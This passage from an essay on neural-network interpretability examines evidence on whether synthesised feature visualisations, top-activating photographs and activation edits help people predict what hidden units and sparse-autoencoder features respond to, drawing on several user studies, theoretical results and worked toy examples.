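The machine interpretability score adds to this, because the program only compares how similar the pictures are, with no hypothesis about the unit, and still predicts people's scores almost as well as the noise in the data allows. That doesn't prove that people solve the task in the same way, since someone who had correctly worked out "snouts" would also choose the beagle. The program's measure of similarity also isn't limited to colours and shapes. It comes from networks that learned from images and text, so it may treat two dogs as similar because they are both dogs. Still, a high score in this task is weak evidence that a person has identified a concept.

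Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two answers. They argued first that people mostly want explanations to know how a network handles real inputs, so photographs are the right test images. They also noted that advocates of synthesis claim it shows more precisely what a unit responds to, because the optimiser isn't limited to natural images. If so, this knowledge ought to help people predict responses to photographs.

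The second answer seems right to me, though incomplete. A person who learned from a synthesised image that a unit detects stitching should be able to pick the baseball over the bus, whether or not the references look like photographs. The harder version of the task also gives some support. Its test photographs resemble the extreme references less, so matching by appearance should work less well, and scores with photographic references did fall. Scores with synthesised images fell almost to chance, but they should have held up better if those images had been teaching people the underlying concept.

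The objection therefore weakens the claim that photographs give people a better understanding of a unit, but it gives little support to the claim that synthesised images do. An experiment to distinguish these claims would need test images that show what activates the unit without its usual surroundings, or the surroundings without what activates it. Researchers have tried something like this by covering parts of photographs, and photographs were again at least as useful as synthesised images.

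A related complaint is that the synthesised images in the first experiment may have been exaggerations, since they activated their channels about ten times as strongly as the photographs did. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the optimisation once an image activated its channel as strongly as the photographs did. The resulting images had much less contrast and showed hardly anything recognisable. The researchers didn't test these images on participants, but the images seem unlikely to have helped.

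### Newer ways of making the images

The results may be due to an outdated method of synthesis, which dated from 2017 and was known by 2023 to work badly on deeper networks. Zimmermann and colleagues ran at least 2,500 steps of optimisation and, for each unit, searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the images activate it at least as much as the best photograph did. Poor settings are therefore unlikely to explain the results, but a newer method might still have given different ones.

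Fel and colleagues tested MACO, their replacement, on 174 people in 2023. Participants saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a grey square over a different part, and guessed which copy a class output would respond to more strongly. One square covered the part that mattered most to the class output, and the other covered a different object or another part of the same one. The test used three networks, and the classes included peacocks, broccoli and cowboy boots. Some participants saw four MACO images as references, some saw four images made with the older method, and some saw none.

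In a pilot study, people were right 83% of the time even without references. The second square often landed on the background, and they could tell that covering a peacock matters more than covering grass. Fel and colleagues moved the square to make the task harder.

In the main study, MACO images clearly helped, while the older images gave no significant improvement over seeing no images. The odds of a right answer were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with none, and 1.9 times as high as with the older images. If people who saw no images were right 60% of the time, these ratios would mean about 79% with MACO and 66% with the older method. These figures are for plain MACO images. Fading out the parts that the optimiser had barely changed made no significant difference, although Fel and colleagues had expected it to make the images easier to read.

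The objection is therefore partly correct, because results from the 2017 method understate what synthesis can do. But the study had no group that saw photographs, and it tested output classes, whose meaning people already know, instead of hidden units. People may only need to recognise a peacock in the picture to tell that covering the peacock matters. Fel and colleagues acknowledge the earlier finding that photographs are more useful, and attribute it to the synthesised images being unrealistic and being used alone. They recommend using synthesised images to supplement other explanations.

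The ratings that Görgün and colleagues collected show that VITAL's pictures are easier to understand than those of its rivals, but they too leave open whether the pictures help people predict a unit's responses better than photographs would. A comparison with photographs would be especially useful for VITAL, because for a hidden unit it starts from the image patches that activate the unit most. Anyone who can run it already has those patches and could look at them instead. To be worth the time it takes to make, the synthesised picture would have to be more useful than the patches, for example by leaving out irrelevant background such as the grass behind a bird.

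So far, newer generated images have helped people predict a unit's response better than older ones, and photographs have also helped more than the older images. It is still unclear how the newer images compare with photographs on the same hidden units.

### Single units as the wrong target

The remaining objection is that these experiments asked people to understand units that can't be understood. If a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, no set of pictures will suggest a single concept, and low scores may reflect how the network stores its concepts. Using directions or sparse autoencoder features instead of individual units might be a fairer test of synthesised images.

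Zimmermann and colleagues concede that they assumed single units carry meaning, but they point out that people did much better than chance, so the assumption can't be completely wrong. The reply also doesn't explain why photographs helped more than synthesised images. People saw the same mixed units with both kinds of picture, so mixing explains only why scores were low overall. Mixing would explain the difference only if mixed units were harder to show in synthesised images, for instance because the optimiser blends a cat and a car into one picture. The experiments didn't test this possibility.

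There is some evidence that directions are easier to understand than single units. Klindt and colleagues grouped similar activations in an early layer of a ResNet-50 and used the centre of each group as a direction. They used a program to score how much the top five photographs for each direction resembled one another and how easy the direction's response was to predict. Directions scored higher than single units on both measures, and were still easier to predict when the test images were less extreme. But the pictures were small and came from ten classes, and the program's scores matched people's judgements only moderately well.

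*Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports the MACO experiment again, suggests repeating it with directions in place of single units. The closest study so far is by Colin and colleagues (2026), who used sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers. Their 377 participants did the clicking and describing tasks instead of the two-choice one. On the clicking task, scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, where chance is 50. The highest score was for an ordinary classifier. The four more general networks, including CLIP and DINOv3, were the same size as this classifier but had lower scores. Across the six networks, scores didn't rise with ImageNet accuracy.

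People can evidently learn a good deal about where such features respond, even in recent networks, and the clicking task didn't let them answer by elimination. Their confidence was a poor guide to how interpretable a network was, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which had the lowest score on the task. But everyone saw a MACO image, nine photographs and heat maps of those photographs side by side, so we can't tell from the study which of the three they learned from.

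## Do synthesised images separate causes from correlates?

Photographs helped people predict units' responses more than the older synthesised images did. But the main argument for synthesis is narrower. *Feature Visualization* argued in 2017 that optimisation leaves out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a response, such as the rest of the face when a unit responds to a snout. A synthesised image could leave these things out and still be hard to interpret, so the claim has to be tested separately.

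### A unit with two inputs

Suppose a unit computes

f = 2·snout + 0.2·ear

where each input runs from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully visible). The snout matters ten times as much as the ear. In a photograph that shows both, covering the ear lowers the response from 2.2 to 2.0, while covering the snout lowers it to 0.2.

The photographs that activate this unit most show both snouts and ears, because dogs have both. If the two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, the ear's covariance with the response is 92% of the snout's. Someone looking only at photographs would be unlikely to notice that the ear hardly affects the response.

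Optimisation also hides this, because the response is highest when both inputs are 1, so the best image has a perfect snout and ear. The gradient does contain the difference, since each step raises the snout ten times as much as the ear. With a step size of 0.1, the snout reaches 1 after 5 steps, when the ear is only at 0.1. The ear reaches 1 after 50 steps, and the finished image doesn't show which grew faster.

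This result depends on limiting each input separately. In a real image, space is limited too, and an ear takes up room that another snout could fill. Other limits give different pictures for the same unit:

| Limit on the image | Snout | Ear |
|---|---|---|
| Each input at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| snout + ear at most 1 | 1 | 0 |
| snout² + ear² at most 1 | 0.995 | 0.0995 |

Only the last limit preserves the ratio between the weights, and we have no reason to expect the limits on real images to do the same. An ear in a synthesised image is therefore weak evidence that ears matter much to the unit, and ears may still affect the unit even if the image doesn't show one.

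Optimisation has an advantage over photographs when the ear's weight is zero or negative. With a weight of 0, the gradient for the ear is also 0, so optimisation does not push the image towards having one, although the photographs still show ears. With a weight of −0.2, the best image has a snout and no ear, even though nearly every photograph that excites the unit has both.

Networks can have good reasons to learn negative weights. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, describe a model with two inputs. One is a useful signal mixed with a disturbance, x₁ = z + η, and the other is the disturbance alone, x₂ = η. The best model subtracts them:

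x₁ − x₂ = z

The second input gets a weight of −1, although it is statistically unrelated to z. For example, x₁ might be how dark the middle of a photograph is, and x₂ how dark the whole photograph is. The darkness of the middle depends on the lighting and on whether a dog's nose is there. An image optimised for this unit would show a dark spot in very bright surroundings, while the photographs that activate it most would show noses in all kinds of light. The synthesised image correctly shows that brightness affects the unit, but a person could easily conclude from it that the network associates noses with bright light.

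### How a regulariser puts the ear back

These advantages depend on how strongly the researcher pushes the image to look natural. Suppose the optimiser subtracts a penalty of λ(snout − ear)², which treats a snout without an ear as unnatural. If the ear's weight is 0, any positive λ brings the ear back in full, because drawing it costs no activation. If the weight is −0.2, the best image has a complete snout and, for any λ above 0.1,

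ear = 1 − 0.1/λ

At λ = 1 the ear is at 0.9, although it lowers the unit's response.

### Covering part of a photograph

Someone who knows what causes a unit to respond should be able to predict how covering part of a picture will change the response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square covering part of it. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would score 50%.

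The squares were 90 pixels wide, or 40% of the picture's width, and had the average colour of the pixels they hid. The study used 18 units, chosen at random from two branches of nine layers. 323 crowd workers took part, and the analysis used 50 in each of five groups, all of whom had passed checks on their attention and understanding of the task.

Four of the groups saw nine reference images beside each question. The first saw synthesised images made by the 2017 method, the second saw photographs that strongly excited the unit, the third saw five photographs and four synthesised images, and the fourth saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important region. The fifth group saw no references.

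People scored 67% with synthesised images, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no references. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others. Two experts, Zimmermann and Borowski themselves, completed every version and scored just 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers.

A score of 60% without references shows that the two covered copies alone contained clues to the answer. People might assume, for example, that a unit responds to the main object in a picture. Zimmermann and colleagues tested several such simple rules. Choosing the copy that left the main object more visible scored 63%, and so did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied region. The reference images therefore raised scores only about 4 points above rules that don't use them.

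Careless workers are unlikely to explain such similar scores. Before the main experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated Borowski and colleagues' two-choice comparison with 260 crowd workers. They scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthesised images, so the scores of workers recruited in the same way can show a large difference when there is one.

Average scores also varied widely between units. People did well on a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, colours that were easy to see in both the references and the test pictures. On most units they scored close to 50% or a little above, and on one they scored clearly below. They tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. People who saw synthesised images also agreed with one another less than people who saw photographs.

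### What the missing difference permits

The test found no significant difference between the references, but this does not show that they were equally good. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, points out that a conventional p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but not for it. A small study would also find no significant difference between two methods, even if one were much better.

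Zimmermann and colleagues give margins of error of about 3 or 4 points for most of these scores, equal to two standard errors. The margin for a difference between two such scores is about √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. If people scored 67% with synthesised images and 66% with photographs, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points in favour of photographs to 6 in favour of synthesised images.

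To argue that two methods are practically equivalent, a researcher first has to decide how large a difference would matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains how to then use two one-sided tests to rule out a difference that large in either direction. Zimmermann and colleagues did not report such a test. With the rounded figures above, their data would pass if only differences of 10 points or more mattered, but fail if a difference of 3 points did. Since any kind of reference improved scores by only about 7 points, 3 points would be a fair share of the benefit.

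The experiment therefore gives good evidence against a large advantage for synthesised images on this task, but a small one remains possible. Zimmermann and colleagues accurately report that they found no evidence of better causal understanding. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that the method provides no causal understanding beyond what simpler alternatives offer, which the data don't quite establish.

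The task may also have been too coarse to test the claim. A square 40% as wide as the picture will often cover a dog's snout and ear together, so a person who knew which one mattered would gain nothing. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that using squares of a fixed size and shape limited how precisely they could cover the important part. Even the blurred photographs, which marked the important region in other pictures, helped no more than ordinary ones.

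Studies of newer synthesis methods have not settled the question. Fel and colleagues used a similar covering task and concluded that MACO images help people understand a network causally, but they did not compare the images with photographs. Görgün and colleagues asked people how well an image made for a hidden unit matched the photographs that excite it most. An image could score lower on this measure because it isolates the cause, which is what synthesis is supposed to do. If a unit responds to branches and the photographs that excite it most show birds on branches, an image of branches alone will match them less well than one that includes a bird.

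### Editing one feature and redrawing the picture

Covering part of an image can't separate properties that occupy the same place. For example, a square that hides the whiteness of a bird's tail also hides the tail. But a researcher can change how strongly the network represents one property and turn the result back into an image.

An earlier method, *DiG-IN* (2023), uses a diffusion model to edit a photograph so that a chosen neuron's activation rises or falls. In a photograph of a fiddler crab, raising one neuron's activation emphasised the sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. These edits are clearer evidence that the neuron responded to the beach than unedited photographs of crabs on beaches could be. As with other learned priors, though, some of the change may come from the diffusion model.

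In *From Activation to Intervention*, Jianyang Gu and colleagues edit the network's activations instead. They focus on sparse autoencoder features that respond to the same regions of the same photographs but represent different things. For example, one feature may represent whether a pattern is present and another how dense it is, even though the two features' top photographs and heat maps look nearly identical.

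The method starts by running a photograph through DINOv3 or SigLIP 2, two vision networks that divide it into 256 patches. For each patch, the researchers change the activations by

h′ = h + (γ − 1) · z · w

Here h is the patch's original list of activations, z is how active the chosen feature is, and w is the feature's direction. Setting γ to 1 leaves the patch unchanged. If z is 3, setting γ to 2 adds 3w and setting it to 0 subtracts 3w, which removes the feature. Adding only the difference avoids the errors the autoencoder makes when it rebuilds activations. The edit applies only to the patches that account for at least 80% of the feature's total activation, so the rest of the picture stays the same.

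The edited activations pass through the network's last layer, and a decoder turns them into a picture. A viewer then compares pictures with the feature weakened and strengthened. For one feature, the photographs suggested pale tail feathers, but they also fit a certain tail position or birds in flight. Strengthening the feature turned the tail bright white, which favours the colour explanation.

### What the reconstructions added

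Gu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a collection of car photographs, and two collections of bird photographs, NABirds and CUB. For each combination of collection and network, they chose 1,000 features at random from those that met their criteria, and five pairs of test photographs per feature. The network's overall representations of the two photographs in a pair were very similar, but one photograph activated the feature much more strongly than the other. This makes the task much harder to solve by general appearance than choosing between a beagle and a bus.

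The judge was GPT-5.6-Terra, a model from OpenAI. It saw an explanation of the feature and picked the photograph that it expected to activate the feature more. Guessing would score 50%. With features from DINOv3, its scores were:

| Explanation | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Top examples | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
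| Top examples and reconstructions | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation examples | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of picture | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

On NABirds, adding reconstructions to the top examples raised the judge's accuracy by 1.9 points, while adding low-activation examples raised it by 6.7. Reconstructions still added 1.8 points when the judge already had both kinds of photograph, or about 90 more correct answers out of 5,000, so they probably provide some information that the photographs lack. If only one can be added, low-activation photographs are the better choice because they help more and are much easier to obtain.

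The published instructions for the version with all three kinds of picture mention heat maps of the top examples, but those for the version with only top and low-activation examples do not. If the pictures differed in the same way, the heat maps may have contributed to the final gain.

On ImageNet, reconstructions made the judge worse at predicting DINOv3's features. Adding them to top examples lowered its score from 74.7% to 71.4%, and adding them to both top and low-activation examples lowered it from 76.9% to 76.2%. For SigLIP 2's features on the same photographs, reconstructions raised the score slightly in both cases. Gu and colleagues note that ImageNet's categories are broader, which makes the right photograph easier to identify without reconstructions, but this could explain only a smaller gain, not a loss. The DINOv3 autoencoder for ImageNet also had larger errors than the DINOv3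 autoencoders for the other collections, so its features may have been harder to edit cleanly.

The benefit of reconstructions largely disappeared when the judge used a written description instead of the pictures. In a smaller test with 200 NABirds features, the judge wrote a one-sentence description from the pictures and then used only that sentence. It scored 67.3% with descriptions based on top and low-activation examples, and 67.1% when reconstructions were added. When the judge looked at the pictures directly, reconstructions raised its score from 69.4% to 72.9%. A single sentence was apparently too short to include the information they added.

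### Whether the new picture excites the feature

A reconstruction also depends on the decoder, which Singh, Zheng and colleagues (2026) developed in *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* as part of a system for generating images. Researchers train this kind of decoder by penalising differences from the original photograph in pixels and overall appearance, and by rewarding pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones (*RAE-AR*, 2026). The reward encourages realistic detail whether or not the activations encode it. If white tails usually come with dark wings, the decoder might darken the wings too, and the image would again mix causes with correlates.

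Gu and colleagues checked this in part by feeding the new pictures back into the network. When they edited a single patch feature, its activation moved in the intended direction 64.4% of the time, which is modest because an edit with no consistent effect would achieve about 50%. A viewer who sees a tail turn white may conclude that the feature responds to white tails, even when the new picture doesn't activate it any more than the original did.

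The check worked better for features of the whole image. DINOv3 summarises the image in a separate list of activations, but the decoder can't generate images from that list. So Gu and colleagues found the patch features that contributed most to a summary feature and edited them all at once. These edits moved the summary feature in the intended direction 87.0% of the time.

They also tried changing the patches along the plain gradient, which is close to what activation maximisation does to pixels. At one strength, this raised the summary feature by 342.5 inside the network, but after the decoder had drawn the picture and the network had processed it again, the feature was 18.5 below its starting point. An edit of the same size using 128 patch features raised it by 91.1 inside the network, and 31.9 of that remained after the same steps. The pictures made by following the gradient also soon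 became incoherent.

### Other judges, including people

Ferrando and colleagues also edit features, but they ask a language model to describe the result instead of generating an image. They examined the 300 features for which descriptions from edits and from photographs differed most in how well they matched the active region. In one network, InternVL3, the descriptions based on top photographs with heat maps named an animal for 125 features that the edits had linked to the background. This count assumes the edits were right, and the features were chosen because the methods disagreed, so it doesn't show how often photographs mislead in general.

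Edits alone did less well in a broader test. Ferrando and colleagues generated images from each description and measured how often these images activated the feature more than random photographs did. For the network in Gemma 3, they did so 68% of the time when the descriptions came from edits, 79% when they came from photographs with heat maps and 84% when they came from both. As with Gu and colleagues' reconstructions, the edits were most useful when added to real examples.

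Both studies used models as judges, and people may use edited pictures differently. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar technique on people, though for a network's output instead of a hidden unit. The network classified two kinds of imaginary animal built from blocks, which differed mainly in leg position. Colour also influenced its answers, while the background had no consistent effect. The network can run backwards, so the researchers could turn edited activations into a picture without training a separate decoder.

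One group of 62 people saw rows of pictures in which an edit gradually changed the network's answer. Another group of 71 saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures, sorted by the network's output. Both groups then said which of five properties mattered to the network. The first group was right 84.5% of the time and the second 80.8%, but the difference was not significant.

People scored much higher on noticing colour with the edited pictures (82.3%) than with the grid (59.2%), but lower on the background (79.0% compared with 95.8%). The edits had changed the background very slightly, by about a tenth as much as the animals' colour. Twenty-one people mentioned seeing this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered to the network.

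## Do extreme inputs show how a unit normally behaves?

Galleries show a unit near its maximum activation, but most pictures excite it far less. People also predict these weaker responses less well, so they may learn little about the rest of a unit's behaviour from the inputs that excite it most.

### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose x measures how much of a dog's snout a picture shows, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Two units respond to it as follows:

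f(x) = x¹⁰

g(x) = x^0.1

Both units have their minimum output of 0 when no snout is visible (x = 0) and their maximum of 1 when the whole snout is visible (x = 1), so the image that activates either unit most strongly shows a complete snout. But when half the snout is visible, the first unit's output, f, is about 0.001 and the second's, g, is about 0.93. The first unit responds only to nearly complete snouts, while the second responds to almost any trace of one. If all values of x were equally common, f would average 0.09 and g 0.91.

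Suppose a person knows which inputs give a unit's lowest and highest activations, and what those activations are. For any other input, they could simply guess the value halfway between the two and never be wrong by more than half the range. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two extreme inputs can guarantee a smaller error.

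The proof uses pairs of functions made of straight lines. In the snout example, one function stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then climbs to 1. The other climbs to 1 by x = 0.5 and stays there. At x = 0.5 the first gives 0 and the second gives 1, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. Neither function falls as x rises, so knowing that showing more of the snout never lowers the response doesn't help.

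Geirhos and colleagues worked through increasingly strong assumptions about the unit:

| What a person knows about the unit | Do the extremes allow reliable prediction? |
|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is part of a neural network | No |
| It is made of straight pieces | No |
| It only ever rises, or only ever falls | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downwards) | No |
| Its steepness has a known limit | Only whether a response is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the limit is low |
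| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No |
| It is a straight line in one input | Yes, exactly |
| It is constant | Yes, exactly |

Even if we know that a unit computes a weighted sum, its extreme inputs may not show how it responds to other inputs. Suppose one unit's activation equals the amount of snout in a picture, and another's equals 1 minus the amount of grass, with both amounts measured from 0 to 1. Both units reach their maximum when the picture has a full snout and no grass, and their minimum when it has full grass and no snout. But a picture with the maximum amount of both gives 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser could help with weighted sums, since the best image may then show each input in proportion to its weight.

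The same reasoning applies to the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, because two simple functions can have the same five or ten highest points and still behave very differently near those points.

### Worst cases and typical units

The theorem describes the worst case, and training may seldom produce such units. Geirhos and colleagues respond that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which a network could easily learn. But they admit that nobody knows how often this happens, because finding out would require a much better theory of what training tends to produce.

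The theorem's standard for a prediction is also its largest error on any possible input, including static. People who use a network mostly care about photographs, and a prediction could be accurate for nearly all of them and still fail this standard. The result rules out a guarantee for every unit, but a method could still work well for most units.

People do beat chance with synthesised images, as Borowski and colleagues' participants did. Geirhos and colleagues say this is consistent with the theorem because the two-choice task is easier than predicting the response to any input, and because the participants' assumptions may have happened to suit the units in the experiment. Someone who expects half a snout to produce a weak response will be right about f and wrong about g, and the extreme images can't show which of the two units they are looking at. Measuring the unit's response to a few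 ordinary photographs would show which it is.

If prediction depends on simplicity, people should find simpler units easier to understand. Geirhos and colleagues tested this using human scores for 84 units in InceptionV1. They started from each unit's top 20 photographs, optimised them further, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. Units whose gradients changed direction less at the start were somewhat easier for people to understand (correlation −0.36). But a second measure, of how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, was almost uncorrelated with the human scores (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

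### Reaching the right output by a different route

Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether a synthesised image affects a network in the same way as a photograph. They used the 2017 method to make images for ten randomly chosen output classes of InceptionV1. Each output is trained to respond to a known class, so the test doesn't depend on interpreting a hidden unit.

For each layer, they measured how similarly two images activated the units, using a correlation based on the order of the activations. They then put the result on a scale set by real photographs:

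similarity = (r_synth − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_synth is the correlation for a synthesised image compared with photographs of its class, r_same for photographs of one class compared with each other, and r_diff for photographs of different classes. If these were 0.25, 0.4 and 0.2, the similarity would be (0.25 − 0.2)/(0.4 − 0.2) = 0.25. A score of 1 means the synthesised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do.

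The similarity score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those first two thirds, a synthesised cat and a photograph of a cat activated the units about as differently as photographs of a cat and a pizza would. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the network processes synthesised images differently from natural ones, even when it reaches the right output, so the synthesised images do not explain how it processes natural images.

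Different backgrounds can't easily explain this, because two photographs of cats also have different backgrounds. Geirhos and colleagues considered whether the synthesised images were unfamiliar to the network. They repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs, one of which contained only things outside the network's 1,000 classes. Two photographs of the same kind of thing from these collections still produced much more similar activations than a synthesised image and a photograph did, except in the last few layers. Ordinary unfamiliarity is therefore not enough to explain the result, though synthesised images may be stranger than anything in either collection.

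The test covered one network from 2014 and one way of making images. VITAL, which matches the activations of real photographs in several layers, would probably score much higher. But a high score wouldn't prove that an image is a good explanation. Top photographs pass automatically because they are photographs. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass and a synthesised image of a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass, but a viewer would wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. An image without the cow would explain the unit better but might score lower.

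The result is still good reason not to treat a recognisable picture as proof of how a network recognises something. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to explore rather than to confirm, and always alongside other methods such as real examples. They and others have also shown that people with access to a network can make its synthesised images or top photographs misleading.

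### A brain model with known answers

Researchers seldom know in advance what a hidden unit responds to, but neuroscientists have spent decades studying what excites particular regions of the brain. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, used that knowledge to test synthesised images. TRIBE v2 is a network that predicts activity in brain scans. Bladon and Bent gave it the internal activations of a second network, trained on video, and optimised still images to maximise

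(average predicted activity in one region) − (average predicted activity elsewhere)

with a small penalty on the strength of the waves that make up the image. Without the subtraction, the images tended to excite many regions at once. The method used no generator, so a learned prior could not have supplied any faces in the results.

They made five images for each of seven regions. From visual area V1 to V4, the images progressed from small slanted edges to curves two or three times as large, which matches what neuroscientists have found. The images for a region that responds to motion were still, but contained streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. All five images for the face region had facial features such as eyes, noses or mouths.

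The images for a region that responds to places showed only parallel lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as scenes or buildings. They knew which region each image was for, which makes it easier to recognise what the region responds to. Someone who didn't know might have concluded that this one responds to lines.

The responses were also unusually strong. The synthesised image raised the predicted activity of the face region to 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a drawing of one and −0.020 for random noise. The comparison used only one photograph, so the ratio of about four to one is a rough guide. Even so, as with the two snout units, someone who knew only that the region responds to faces and that its activity can reach 0.339 could not predict the 0.080 for the photograph.

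Images with higher activation weren't reliably more face-like. A colour version reached an activation of 0.343, but partly by adding a fine texture over the face. Among the five runs, the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent therefore recommend looking at several runs to choose representative images. Their results are about the model's predictions, and they have not tested the images on a brain.

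### One neuron in several collections of text

Real examples don't have these strange textures, but they depend on the collection a researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched different collections for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meanings of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described events. In novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

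Anyone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear and apparently well-supported explanation. Other neurons also showed different patterns in different collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues used about 625,000 sentences from four collections and had two people look for patterns in sets of ten, without telling them whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. On average, each neuron had about 2.5 different patterns across the collections.

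They also tried random directions. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern was therefore no evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. Image networks may differ, since mixing AlexNet's units at random removed most of the concepts that Bau and colleagues could match.

The main explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so they form clusters. Suppose a neuron's average activation is 3 for questions about songs, 1 for recipes and −2 for tax advice. Its top sentences will be about songs. In a collection with no songs, where battles average 2 and football 0, its top sentences will be about battles. Each list looks consistent because it comes from one cluster, even if the neuron has no particular connection with either subject.

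A few unusual sentences made the illusion worse. The 1% of Quora sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the lists of 56 of the 768 neurons. But the illusion remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed these sentences, and even when they removed the most distant 10%. The annotators also differed widely in how often they found a pattern, so some patterns may have been imaginary.

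Bolukbasi and colleagues found better evidence by examining the whole range of activations. They divided the sentences in each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. Within a single collection, the count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. The pattern held in all four collections for only 1.9% of pairs, but that is still far more than expected by chance. Some neurons therefore carry consistent information about certain words, although a list of top sentences is a poor way to find it.

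Extreme inputs may be less misleading for neurons with a narrower function. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studied neurons that promote one next word, which are more likely to behave consistently. The passages that most activated each neuron came from at least two parts of a very varied collection of text. This reduces the risk of mistaking a pattern specific to one collection for the neuron's meaning, but the study did not examine how the neurons behave at lower activations.

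### Below the top examples

Even within one varied collection, the examples change further down the ranking. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds weakly to other landmarks. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), a method that labels units in image networks, produced labels that usually fitted the top 0.1% of photographs well. Photographs in the top 1% and 5% often showed things only slightly related to the label, even for the units that were easiest to interpret. Labels for simple properties such as colours fitted these photographs better than labels for complicated concepts did.

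If weak activations have little effect on a model, it matters less that a feature's strongest examples may not be typical. The post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the bridge feature represents the bridge at very high activations, but objects to defining a feature by its strongest examples. A commenter on the post agrees, but points out that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions less than removing strong ones, so it makes sense to weight each example by its activation. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on each of ten passages about the bridge and 1 on each of ninety passages about other places. Only 10% of the passages are about the bridge, but they account for 100/190, or 53%, of the total activation.

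In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set one unit at a time to zero in the image classifier ResNet-50 and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each photograph. They then added up the sizes of these changes, starting with the photographs that activated the unit most.

| Photographs included | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
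|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 photographs) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 photographs) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

The 100 strongest photographs have about seven and a half times as much effect on the output as a typical 100, but they account for only 1.5% of the total effect because there are so few of them. The total includes many tiny changes, some of which helped the network and some of which harmed it, so a person may not need to understand all of them. Still, a gallery of 15 photographs leaves out nearly all of the unit's effect on the output.

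### Different concepts at different strengths

Weak activations are less of a problem when they show less obvious versions of the concept that activates the unit strongly, as they do for some units. Oikarinen and Weng describe a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to birds throughout its range, though to different kinds at different strengths. Another unit is polysemantic, responding to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs at lower ones, but its top photographs don't show the dogs.

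In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) looked for such changes systematically. They divided the activations of each unit in a ResNet-18 into five ranges. For each range, a program searched for the combination of up to three labelled concepts, such as "street and not sky", that best matched the parts of the pictures where the unit's activation fell in that range.

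In the lowest range, 93% of units had labels such as "black or blue or grey". The program also produced such labels for untrained networks, so these activations apparently represent no specific concept. The share fell to 37% in the second range and close to zero in the top three. The weakest responses may therefore need no explanation, but those in the middle of the range do.

Many units became more specific as their activation rose. Lower activations often matched general things such as buildings or sky, and higher ones matched particular objects within them. The top photographs for such a unit show the right subject but make the concept look narrower than it is. Other units matched unrelated subjects at different activation levels, including one whose ranges matched windmills, closets and amusement parks.

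When La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand across five activation ranges, about 85% responded to unrelated concepts. An earlier study that considered only the highest activations found this for 31% of units. Looking at five ranges gives more chances to find something unrelated, and La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective. But the difference is large enough to suggest that galleries of top examples make units look much more consistent than they are.

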